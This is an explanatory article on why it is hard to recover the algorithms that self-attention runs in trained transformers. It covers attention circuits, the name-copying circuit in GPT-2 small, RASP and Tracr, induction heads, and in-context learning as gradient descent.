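# Why it is hard to recover the algorithms that self-attention runs in trained transformers

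## What an attention layer computes, and what it means to recover an algorithm

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer's central component is self-attention, which moves information between positions in a text, so that what the network computes at one word can depend on words far back. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve, but nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find those rules. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, defines the field as reverse engineering networks from their learned weights down to algorithms that people can interpret.

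The formula for self-attention takes a few lines, and anyone with a copy of a model can inspect every number it computes. But it is hard to describe what the computation does in terms shorter than the numbers themselves.

### From text to a prediction

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table, called the embedding, turns each token into a vector. Attention has no built-in way to represent token order, so the model needs a signal for position. Vaswani and colleagues added sine and cosine waves of different frequencies to these vectors.

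From then on the model keeps one running vector per token position, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the results of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because all the layers pass information through it and it does no processing itself. Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers* explains the design in code, using the sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which has a stream 12,288 numbers wide, 96 layers, and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

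After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into logits, one number for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities at the final position are the model's prediction for the next token.

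Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which transforms each position separately. The MLP layer consists of neurons, each of which takes the dot product of the stream with one weight vector, applies a nonlinear function to the result, and adds a second weight vector, scaled by the function's output, to the stream. One neuron's computation is nearly trivial, but GPT-3 has 49,152 neurons in every layer. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues left them out of the models they analysed, largely because they had made little progress in understanding them.

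Layer normalisation is a smaller obstacle. In most current designs, it stabilises training by subtracting the vector's mean, dividing by its standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and offset before a layer reads the stream. An analyst can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weights, because the rest is a fixed linear map plus a constant. The division depends on the input, so it rescales contributions by a different amount for each text and layer, which makes contributions from different layers hard to compare.

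### Inside one attention head

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. From it a head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$, all much shorter than the stream itself (128 numbers in GPT-3). The head then scores every position $j$ against the current position $i$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

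Here $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where training barely moves the weights, hence the division. A causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that a prediction cannot draw on text that comes after it. A softmax over the scores gives the attention pattern $A_{ij}$, the share of position $i$'s attention that goes to position $j$. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, writes the result back to the stream:

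$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The layer adds up these outputs over all its heads.

Written this way, the formulas show that the four matrices act only in two pairs. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, the QK circuit, determines which positions the head attends to. The product $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from them. Elhage and colleagues found that this split commonly causes errors in small models. Suppose a single head has learned the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its QK circuit sends attention back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV circuit responds to "keep" by raising the logits of both "mind" and "bay". This also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because nothing in the head links the preposition to the noun.

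The split also explains why a plot of attention weights can be misleading. The weights for each query token must sum to one, even when no token is relevant to the head. In that case, much of the weight often goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero, which adds almost nothing to the head's output.

In a one-layer model without MLPs, an analyst can multiply both circuits through to the vocabulary to get two tables, one with a score for every pair of current and earlier tokens and one with the effect of every attended token on every logit. These tables are not enough for a model with more layers, because the queries, keys and values of later heads depend on what earlier heads wrote. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. It lets a stack of heads carry out a procedure in steps. For example, an induction head uses an earlier head's output to find an earlier occurrence of the current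 token and copy the token that followed it.

### One operation, many rules

Every head in every transformer performs the same operation of scoring, normalising, averaging and adding. The head's weights determine which rule it carries out, such as "copy the previous token", and the text determines which tokens the rule applies to. Self-attention can be called a meta-algorithm in this sense, though the phrase is not an established technical term.

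If we record an attention-only model's attention patterns on some text and hold them fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, ignoring layer normalisation. A different text produces different patterns, and so a different linear function. *Attention as a Hypernetwork* (2024) develops the related idea that multi-head attention generates the weights of a small linear network and then applies that network.

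Theorists have proved stronger versions in which the attention weights never change. *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers*, by Hu, Liu and colleagues, constructs a two-layer attention module with frozen weights that emulates a class of algorithms, including linear regression and gradient descent. The prompt encodes which algorithm to run. In *Fixed Universal Transformers*, Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) prove that one fixed attention-only transformer can reproduce every transformer of a given shape when only the embedding table varies. They also prove that random attention weights almost surely suffice if the embedding is wide enough.

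With $H \ge 2$ heads per layer and $L$ layers, any simulation that reproduces the target's attention patterns needs an embedding dimension above $H^{L/2}$. For GPT-3's 96 layers of 96 heads, that is more than $10^{95}$, so the theorem does not describe anything that happens in a large language model. It is still a reason to doubt that one can read an algorithm off the attention weights alone. Liu and colleagues trained embeddings around random, frozen attention weights and got near-perfect accuracy on bracket matching, even though those weights contain no trace of the task. The bracket-matching rule appears only when one multiplies the weights through the embedding.

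### Expressible, learned, recovered

Theorems like these establish what attention can express. They don't show that a particular trained model has learned a rule, or that researchers have recovered the rule from the model and checked it. People often confuse these three claims. Copying a name from earlier in the text is a good example of the differences between them.

Writing down weights that copy names is enough to show that attention can express name-copying, and it requires no trained model. In these weights, the QK circuit gives names high scores, and the OV circuit turns each name's vector into a boost for that name's logit. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) makes the same kind of argument on a much larger scale, with hard-coded weights that execute programs when the transformer runs in a loop.

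Whether a model has learned the rule is a question about that model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary". Over 100,000 sentences the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the same model's accuracy on the task at about 80%, so even the size of the behaviour seems to depend on the prompts and the scoring.)

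More than one rule could produce this behaviour. "Output the name that appears only once" and "output the name that differs from the latest one" agree on every sentence in the set, but when both names appear twice, only the second still gives an answer. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated Mary's name, and the model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from under 1%. An extra mention of John did no harm. Neither change would have affected a model that only avoided the latest name, so repetition clearly influences GPT-2 small's output. But the model still got most of the altered sentences right when no name appeared only once, so the first rule cannot be the whole explanation either.

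Evidence from the weights is more direct. Wang and colleagues found three heads in the later layers that attend from the end of the sentence to the right name. The researchers tested whether these heads copy the name by taking the residual stream at a name, multiplying it by a head's OV circuit and then by the unembedding, and checking whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads attend to names in the same way, but their OV circuits lower the logit of whatever name they attend to.

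So GPT-2 small has learned attention heads that can copy names. That does not yet explain how it picks Mary over John or prove that these heads produce the answer. To claim they have recovered the algorithm, researchers need a proposed mechanism and experiments that could prove it wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include this requirement in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, which they limit to causal and falsifiable explanations.

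The simplest such experiment is ablation, which switches a part off to see what changes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) distinguishes zero ablation, which sets the part's output to zero, from mean ablation, which substitutes an average, and resampling ablation, which substitutes a value from some other input. Activation patching replaces a part's output on one input with its output on another, chosen to reveal what information the part carries. The two methods overlap, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives "resample ablation" as another name for patching. But they can give different results. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that when several parts each carry enough signal to flip an output, patching any one of them flips it, while ablating any one of them may not.

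Wang and colleagues used these tools to assemble a circuit, a subset of the model's parts and their connections that researchers consider responsible for one behaviour. Their circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred before. Others pass this information to the queries of the copying heads, which shifts their attention away from John, so they output the remaining name. Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages and left the MLP layers alone, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) catalogues the choices that affect such a score, including which values are substituted and at which token positions.

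A harder test is to remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then check whether the two still agree. For some sets of heads, chosen by a search for the most damaging ones, they disagreed by up to 3.09, almost the size of the original effect. The account of name-copying in GPT-2 small is therefore a partial recovery, though it was one of the most detailed produced for a language model at the time.

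### Reverse engineering without source code

Recovering an algorithm from a trained transformer is like working out what a compiled program does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the weights to the program's binary, the architecture to the processor, and the activations (the numbers that the network computes on a given input) to memory. He concludes that finding the variables is arguably the central task, because an instruction to add five to a variable is meaningless until we know what the variable represents.

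The counterpart of a program variable is a feature, a property of the input that the model represents internally, often as a direction in the residual stream. Olah admits that it is hard to give a satisfying definition of a feature. The analogy is also imperfect, because a byte of program memory usually represents one thing, whereas many neurons respond to several unrelated features. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. The residual stream also has no natural axes, since rotating it along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would not change the model's behavior.

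It is also less clear where a network's program is. Olah locates it in the weights, but in the constructions above it is in the embedding table or the prompt.

The deepest difference between a compiled program and a trained network is that the program once had source code. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah points out that training goes straight from an objective to a set of weights, with nothing like source code in between. An interpretability researcher therefore can't assume, as a software reverse engineer can, that a readable version ever existed, and the shortest accurate description of a network may be very long. Olah suspects that any interesting network is harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, though not impossible.

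Even a complete account of a model can be unsatisfying if it is too large to keep in mind. Elhage and colleagues could express every weight in their one-layer attention-only models as an effect of tokens on tokens. They compared their understanding to that of someone looking at a large database. The algorithm was no longer a mystery, but with a 50,000-token vocabulary, a single head's expanded OV table has 2.5 billion entries.

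## Writing rules into attention weights by hand

Choosing weights to implement a known rule is much easier than working out the rule from the weights. In *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)*, a programmer sets every weight of a tiny GPT-2-style model so that it continues the sequence "aabaabaab". The model has a single attention head. Its query and key weights make each position attend equally to the latest two tokens, and its value weights turn "a" into 1 and "b" into −1. The head can only average these values, but the average is enough to tell whether the two letters are the same. It is 1 after "aa", when the next letter should be "b", and 0 after "ab" or "ba", when the next letter should be "a".

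Choosing weights one at a time becomes impractical for longer rules, so researchers have developed a language for writing the rules and a compiler that turns them into weights.

### RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Its basic operations match what a transformer's layers can do. A program starts from two sequences, the tokens and their positions (called `indices`), and builds new sequences of the same length.

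Element-wise operations, such as `indices + 1` or `tokens == "x"`, act on each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Attention corresponds to two operations, `select` and `aggregate`. `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a yes-or-no condition, and returns an idealised attention pattern, a grid that records which keys satisfy the condition for each query. `aggregate` averages the values at the selected positions for each query. For example, `select(indices, indices, <=)` selects each position and all the positions before it. Aggregating the values 10, 20, 30 with that grid gives the running averages 10, 15, 20.

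A short program can reverse a text or count how often each letter occurs. To reverse the text, each position selects the position equally far from the other end and copies its token. To count letters, each position selects all positions with the same letter, and a further operation counts them, so "hello" becomes 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

RASP also enforces a transformer's restrictions. Information moves between positions only through `select` and `aggregate`, a condition can compare only two positions at a time, and a program can't loop a number of times that depends on the input. These restrictions let Weiss and colleagues work out how many layers and heads are enough for a given program. Each `aggregate` becomes a head, in a later layer than whatever produces its inputs. Reversing a text takes two layers, because the first has to compute the text's length before the second can use it to select the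 position each token is copied from.

The original RASP language lets a position attend to later tokens, which a language model's causal mask blocks. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses a variant, RASP-L, in which `select` is causal by default.

### The induction rule as weights

The induction rule, which copies whatever followed the current token last time, predicts B after A B C A. A single standard head cannot find B this way, because the key at B would have to contain the token before it, and B's vector starts out with no information about its neighbours. Two heads in successive layers can do it. In RASP the rule takes three lines:

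```
prev  = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
match = select(prev, tokens, ==)
next  = aggregate(match, tokens)
```

The first line is the first head, in which each position selects the one before it and copies that token, so B's position now stores A as its predecessor. The other two lines are the second head, which selects the positions whose predecessor equals the current token and copies the tokens at those positions.

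To turn this into weights, give each fact its own direction in the residual stream, with all the directions perpendicular and of length one. Let $r_i$ stand for "this is position $i$", $u_t$ for "the token here is $t$", $p_t$ for "the previous token was $t$" and $o_t$ for "predict $t$". The first head's two circuits are then

$$W_Q^\top W_K = s\sum_i r_i\, r_{i-1}^\top, \qquad W_O W_V = \sum_t p_t\, u_t^\top$$

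and the second head's are

$$W_Q^\top W_K = s\sum_t u_t\, p_t^\top, \qquad W_O W_V = \sum_t o_t\, u_t^\top$$

The number $s$ is the score for a match (for simplicity it already includes the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$). Everything else scores zero.

The start of the text needs some care. The causal mask leaves the first token nothing to attend to but itself, so the first head would record A as its own predecessor. The second head would then find two matches and copy a mixture of A and B. A start marker in front of the text solves this, as long as the second head gives the marker a very low score. At the final A, the second head then has four tokens to choose from:

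| Position | Token | Predecessor | Score | Weight if $s = 10$ | Weight if $s = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | start marker | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.10 |
| 2 | B | A | $s$ | 0.9999 | 0.71 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.10 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.10 |

The weight on B is $e^s/(e^s+3)$. With a score of 10, the head copies B almost perfectly. With a score of 2, its output is 71% B, 19% A and 10% C, so any later layer designed to read a single token receives a mixture instead.

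Longer texts make the rule even less exact, because every extra token takes a small share of the attention. Weights that implement a rule almost exactly on short texts can therefore implement it badly on long ones. With 1,000 tokens and one match, a score of 10 puts 96% of the weight on the right position, and a score of 2 puts less than 1% there. With 100,000 tokens, even a score of 10 puts only 18% there.

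### Compiling programs with Tracr

Weiss and colleagues worked out which heads and layers a program needs, but did not produce the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that does. It translates each `select` into a QK circuit, each `aggregate` into an OV circuit and each element-wise operation into an MLP layer, which acts as a lookup table or approximates a function piece by piece. The compiler first determines which values each variable can take, then reserves a separate, orthogonal set of dimensions for each variable, assigns the operations to layers so that each comes after its inputs, and assembles the matrices.

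One of their examples computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". On the input x, a, c, x the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled model's residual stream has 14 numbers for each token. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current token is "x", and one holds the answer. Anyone who knows the program can read the computation off the stream.

Tracr deals with blurring by multiplying all attention scores by 100. It also handles the case where nothing matches, which the induction weights above leave open. In RASP a `select` can select nothing, but a real head whose scores are all equal averages the whole text. Tracr requires a start marker and can give it half the score of a match. The marker then scores 50, a match scores 100 and everything else scores 0, so the head attends to the marker only when nothing matches.

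Some RASP programs don't translate directly. Suppose a head should attend wherever condition P or condition Q holds. Adding the two score matrices gives 2 where both hold and 1 where only one does. After multiplication by 100, the positions that satisfy both conditions take practically all the attention, so the head computes "and" instead of "or". Lindner and colleagues prove that no other choice of scores fixes this in general when the two conditions' variables are stored separately. Combining the variables first in an MLP layer avoids the problem but requires many more dimensions. Numerical precision is also a limit. In *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand*, a programmer who tried to compile a standard cryptographic hash function found that Tracr became numerically unstable beyond about 400 tokens, to the point where ones and zeros were indistinguishable.

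### Two constructions from 2026

Other researchers have written down attention weights that carry out learning procedures such as gradient descent, or that simulate general-purpose computers. The simulations often rely on chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate tokens and reads them back. This lets a transformer simulate a Turing machine and so, in principle, run any algorithm. But a Turing machine reaches its memory by moving along a tape, so simulating $t$ steps of an ordinary program this way can take on the order of $t^2$ tokens.

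In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) remove most of that overhead by simulating a Word RAM, an idealised computer that can read any memory cell in one step and is the usual setting for textbook algorithms. Their transformer writes each change to memory as an address and a value. To read a cell, it attends to the latest entry with the right address and copies the value, much as an induction head matches an earlier token and copies the one after it. A program that runs for $t$ steps on an input of length $n$ takes on the order of $t\log^2(n+t)$ tokens, or $t\log(n+t)$ if it avoids multiplication and division.

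Li and colleagues prove this for idealised transformers with hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring positions. The first version also needs a wider model for longer inputs. Two others keep the width fixed, one by passing vectors instead of tokens from step to step and the other by adding a recurrent layer. Both identify an address by a vector of four numbers, and different addresses can have very similar vectors. For numbers up to 1,000, the proof guarantees a gap of only about $2.5 \times 10^{-13}$ between the score of a match and that of a mismatch. An ordinary softmax would have to multiply the scores by about $4 \times 10^{13}$ to give the match the ten-point lead it had in the induction example. A trained model seems unlikely to do anything like this.

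In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write a small transformer's weights directly, without training, and revise them after seeing the test score. They also told the agents to keep the weights understandable. On 13 algorithmic tasks, including sorting, multiplication and edit distance, all 26 runs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 produced models that got every one of 2,000 hidden test examples right. For the greatest common divisor, the agent used a version of Euclid's algorithm that replaces a pair of numbers with their difference and the smaller of the two. A block of three neurons performs this step, and the model repeats the block 1,000 times.

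Besides measuring accuracy, Mehta and colleagues had a separate agent audit each run for hidden training, and they reran the weight-writing code on altered data to confirm that the weights stayed the same. Then they had an agent describe each finished model in at most 200 words, and a fresh session had to rebuild the model from only the task and that description. The rebuilt algorithmic models all scored 100% and had, on average, 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals. Models built without a description had about 2,000 times as many. The descriptions therefore evidently conveyed how the models worked, not just what they were for.

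The results on language were much weaker. The best sentiment classifier relies on 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a rule that flips positive evidence after a negation. The models did worse on paraphrase detection than a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Mehta and colleagues note that the agents mostly reuse known algorithms, and nobody knows an algorithm for most of what a language model does.

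### From "can implement" to "does implement"

As with name-copying, writing a rule into the weights by hand doesn't show that a trained model uses that rule. Weiss and colleagues tested this by training transformers of the size their RASP programs called for on eight tasks. The best network reached at least 99.5% accuracy on seven of them, but the trained attention patterns fully matched the program on only one task, counting letters with a start marker. On reversal, the second layer's head matched the program, but the first layer's head seemed to find the length of the text differently.

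Sorting shows the clearest mismatch between a RASP program and trained networks. The program needs two layers, but networks with one layer averaged 99% accuracy, with nearly uniform attention over the whole text. Weiss and colleagues think these networks count how often each token occurs and use the counts to work out which token belongs at each position, which is possible because the alphabet is small. A network could still learn the two-layer program. When trained with a penalty for departing from the program's attention patterns, it came close to those patterns and sorted with over 99% accuracy.

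Hand-coded transformers can also need fewer parameters than trained ones. Papailiopoulos maintains a public leaderboard for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. The smallest hand-coded entry has 10 parameters and the smallest trained one has 62. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev (2026) got a trained model down to 57 and calls the difference in size from the hand-coded models a "discoverability gap". Even when a network is big enough, training may not find the solution. A 75-parameter version learned to add from only about one random start in ten. With a different training schedule and many more examples of long carries, a nearly identical network learned from all three starts that Zarechnev tried.

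Trained weights are also much messier than compiled ones. Lindner and colleagues showed this by compressing a compiled model's residual stream. They froze the model's layers and trained only the compression matrix, penalizing any difference between each layer's output and the original. The compressed sorting program was still almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (1 is a perfect match). The compiled model had stored each token's target position as a choice among separate dimensions, while the compressed one seemed to store it as a single number. If training changes how a program's variables are stored even under such tight constraints, we have little reason to expect an unconstrained model to store them as a programmer would.

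### What constructions are good for

Compiled models are useful for testing interpretability methods because researchers can check a method's explanation against the known algorithm. With an ordinary trained model, they may be unable to tell whether the explanation is wrong. Researchers have since built benchmarks from compiled models. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement, since a method might exploit their tidy layout and fail on trained models.

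Constructions are also a source of hypotheses, and the induction rule is the most successful example. Elhage and colleagues found heads that carry it out in small attention-only models and traced the mechanism through the weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then looked for such heads in 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. They identified the heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit.

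Induction heads formed abruptly in every model with more than one layer. In the same short window, usually between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, these models became much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The one-layer models formed no induction heads and gained little of this ability.

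The two could still have had a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues used the construction to design an experiment. Because the rule needs two layers only to get the previous token into the key, they changed the architecture to let each key mix in the key of the token before it. One-layer models then made the same improvement, and deeper models made it earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads took away almost all of the ability. They had no such ablations for their largest models, so the evidence there is mostly correlational.

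Later studies have measured induction heads in many other models. The usual score, as *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) defines it, repeats a sequence of $N$ tokens and averages the attention that each token in the second copy pays to the right place in the first:

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1} A_{N+j,\;j+1}$$

A perfect induction head scores 1. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the best head in each of eight small open models scores between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. These scores measure where a head attends, and different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of induction heads that never match on predecessors. Instead, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position after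 it.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) partly explain why training finds this rule, which constructing the weights by hand does not. For a minimal task and a modified transformer, they prove that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and in their experiments only three of those dimensions account for the appearance of an induction head. The time the head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length. So far, the explanation covers only this very simple setting.

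Researchers disagree more about how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off all the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their performance on synthetic sequences to chance, while switching off as many other heads made little difference. But in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that induction heads mattered much less for tasks that a model learns from ten examples in the prompt. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads but keeping the strongest function-vector heads hurt performance about as little as removing random heads, whereas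 removing function-vector heads hurt it badly.

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters when they used Olsson and colleagues' measure, the improvement from early to late tokens. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in three further models. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads behave like induction heads early in training and change later, and they never saw a head change in the other direction. They suspect that the simple copying rule helps a model learn the more complex one. Nobody has yet written down the function-vector heads' rule as explicitly as the three lines of RASP above.

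## Which learning rule attention carries out when a model learns from its prompt

Function-vector heads matter most for prompts made of examples, such as ten words each paired with its opposite, followed by an eleventh word whose opposite the model must supply. A model that answers correctly has learned the task from the prompt without any change to its weights. Its layers must carry out some procedure for using the examples, but with word pairs it is hard even to list the possible procedures. Linear regression, which fits a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) to data, is an easier test case because statisticians have several exact procedures for it, and researchers can check whether a transformer follows one of them.

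### One layer of attention as one gradient step

Suppose a prompt contains $N$ examples, each an input vector $x_i$ with a number $y_i$, and then a query $x_q$. A linear model predicts $w \cdot x$ for some weight vector $w$. Gradient descent starts from a guess for $w$ and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the error is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, one step changes $w$ by

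$$\Delta w = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - w \cdot x_i)\, x_i$$

Starting from $w = 0$, the prediction for the query after one step is

$$\hat{y}_q = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, (x_i \cdot x_q)$$

This is a linear attention head, meaning that its scores multiply the values directly, without a softmax. The keys are $x_i$, the values are $y_i$ and the query is $x_q$. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives weights that make a linear-attention layer take exactly this step. Each token holds an input and its answer side by side. The query and key matrices pick out the input, the value matrix picks out the answer, and the output matrix supplies the learning rate.

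For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on the line $y = 2x$, with a query of 3 and $\eta = 0.1$, the scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. Multiplying the scores by the values 2 and 4 gives 6 and 24, and multiplying the sum of these products by $\eta$ gives a prediction of 3.0, while the true answer is 6. In terms of gradient descent, the slope has moved from 0 to 1.

A second layer can take a second step, although no token stores the slope. The first layer also updates the example tokens by subtracting the prediction of a slope of 1 from each answer, so the values become 1 and 2. The second layer then adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5. Each further layer halves the remaining error.

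The learning rate is fixed in the weights, so it has to suit the scale of the inputs. With $\eta = 0.2$, a single step would have reached 6. With inputs three times as large, (3, 6) and (6, 12), a rate of 0.1 overshoots to a slope of 9.

The one-step formula can also be read as a kernel smoother, which predicts the value at a new point by adding up the known values, giving more weight to those whose inputs are most like the new point. Here the dot product measures similarity, and the formula omits the usual division by the total weight. A layer that outputs 3.0 in this example is both taking a gradient step and kernel smoothing, and no experiment on the layer could separate the two, because the arithmetic is the same. Von Oswald and colleagues point out this equivalence but consider the smoothing view limited because it comes from looking at a single layer. In a deeper stack, the layers keep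 correcting the values, as gradient descent requires.

### What trained toy models do

Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training arrives at these weights by training a single linear-attention layer on a stream of regression problems, each with ten examples and a newly drawn weight vector. The trained layer's error matched that of one gradient step with a well-tuned learning rate.

Two different rules could still agree on typical problems, so the researchers rescaled the inputs beyond the training range, and the trained layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way. Then they applied the layer 50 times in a row, although training had applied it only once. After they damped both updates by the same factor, the error fell identically for the layer and for gradient descent. Finally, they averaged the trained weights with the hand-written ones, after correcting for one arbitrary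 scale factor. Averaging two unrelated networks normally produces one that performs badly, but here the error stayed the same. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) helps explain why training finds this rule, by proving that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one step of gradient descent on such problems.

Models with several attention layers beat plain gradient descent run for as many steps as the model has layers. Von Oswald and colleagues traced this to a variant they call GD++, in which each layer also transforms the inputs, $x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^\top)x_j$, where the columns of $X$ are the example inputs. This shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most, so gradient steps make more even progress. GD++ matched a two-layer model that uses the same weights in both layers, and averaging the model's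 weights with those constructed for GD++ still worked. GD++ also matched the predictions of a model with five separately weighted layers almost perfectly, but averaging the weights raised the error, so the evidence that this model and GD++ share an algorithm is weaker and rests mostly on their outputs.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, studied ordinary transformers, with softmax attention and MLP layers, on regression problems with eight-dimensional inputs. Their 16-layer model's predictions were very close to those of least squares, the exact best fit, and much further from those of one gradient step or an average of the nearest examples. With fewer than eight examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the model's predictions matched those of the shortest one, which least squares conventionally picks. On noisy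 data, the model's predictions were closest to those of ridge regression, which pulls the weights towards zero, with the strength of the pull set to the Bayesian optimum for that amount of noise.

The best-fitting procedure also depended on depth. It was one gradient step for one-layer models (though the fit was poor), ridge regression for two to four layers, and least squares for eight or more.

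Akyürek and colleagues then looked for traces of the procedure inside the model with probes, small models trained to predict a quantity from another model's activations. The probes could recover $\sum_i y_i x_i$, which is 10 in the worked example, from around layer 7, and the least-squares weights, which are 2, from around layer 12. A textbook calculation would produce them in the same order. But the probes worked best when they included a nonlinear layer, whereas the hand-written constructions store both quantities linearly. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, and the model might not use it. Akyürek and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

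Both studies trained models only on regression problems in input–answer format, which more or less forces a model to learn regression. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved closer to language modelling by training on next-token prediction. In their simplest task, each token is the state of a simulated system, and one matrix turns every state into the next. The matrix differs between sequences, so a model has to estimate it from the states so far. They use Hubinger and colleagues' term "mesa-optimiser" for a learning procedure that arises inside a network in this way.

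The gradient-descent construction requires each input to be in the same token as its answer, but here the answer to each state is the next token. During training, the first layer learned to copy the previous state into the current token, as the first head of the induction rule does. A linear probe could then recover the previous state almost perfectly.

The later layers are easiest to understand in the simplest models. One linear-attention layer, given tokens that already contained both states, learned the one-step construction almost exactly. In a six-layer model, the researchers found a formula that replaces each head's 3,200 parameters with 16, and they could average the compressed and trained weights with almost no loss. They still found the formula hard to interpret as an optimiser, so they used probes, which showed the output getting closer with each layer to the next state and to an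 intermediate quantity from their theoretical construction.

In the most informative test on complete transformers with softmax attention, the researchers replaced one attention layer at a time with a linear one trained to imitate its outputs. When the states had enough dimensions, replacing any layer except the first barely changed the error. An induction head needs a sharply peaked softmax to retrieve the best match, so the later layers in these models apparently do something else. The first layer does depend on the softmax, as expected of a layer that copies.

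After training on simulated systems, the models could solve regression problems from examples in the prompt, but their error rose briefly before falling as examples were added. The proposed mechanism also explains this rise. The first layer joins every token to the one before it, so it links each input to its answer and also links each answer to the unrelated input that follows. Least squares applied to the same overlapping pairs has the same early rise. Other researchers have seen a similar rise in large language models, but it may have a different cause there.

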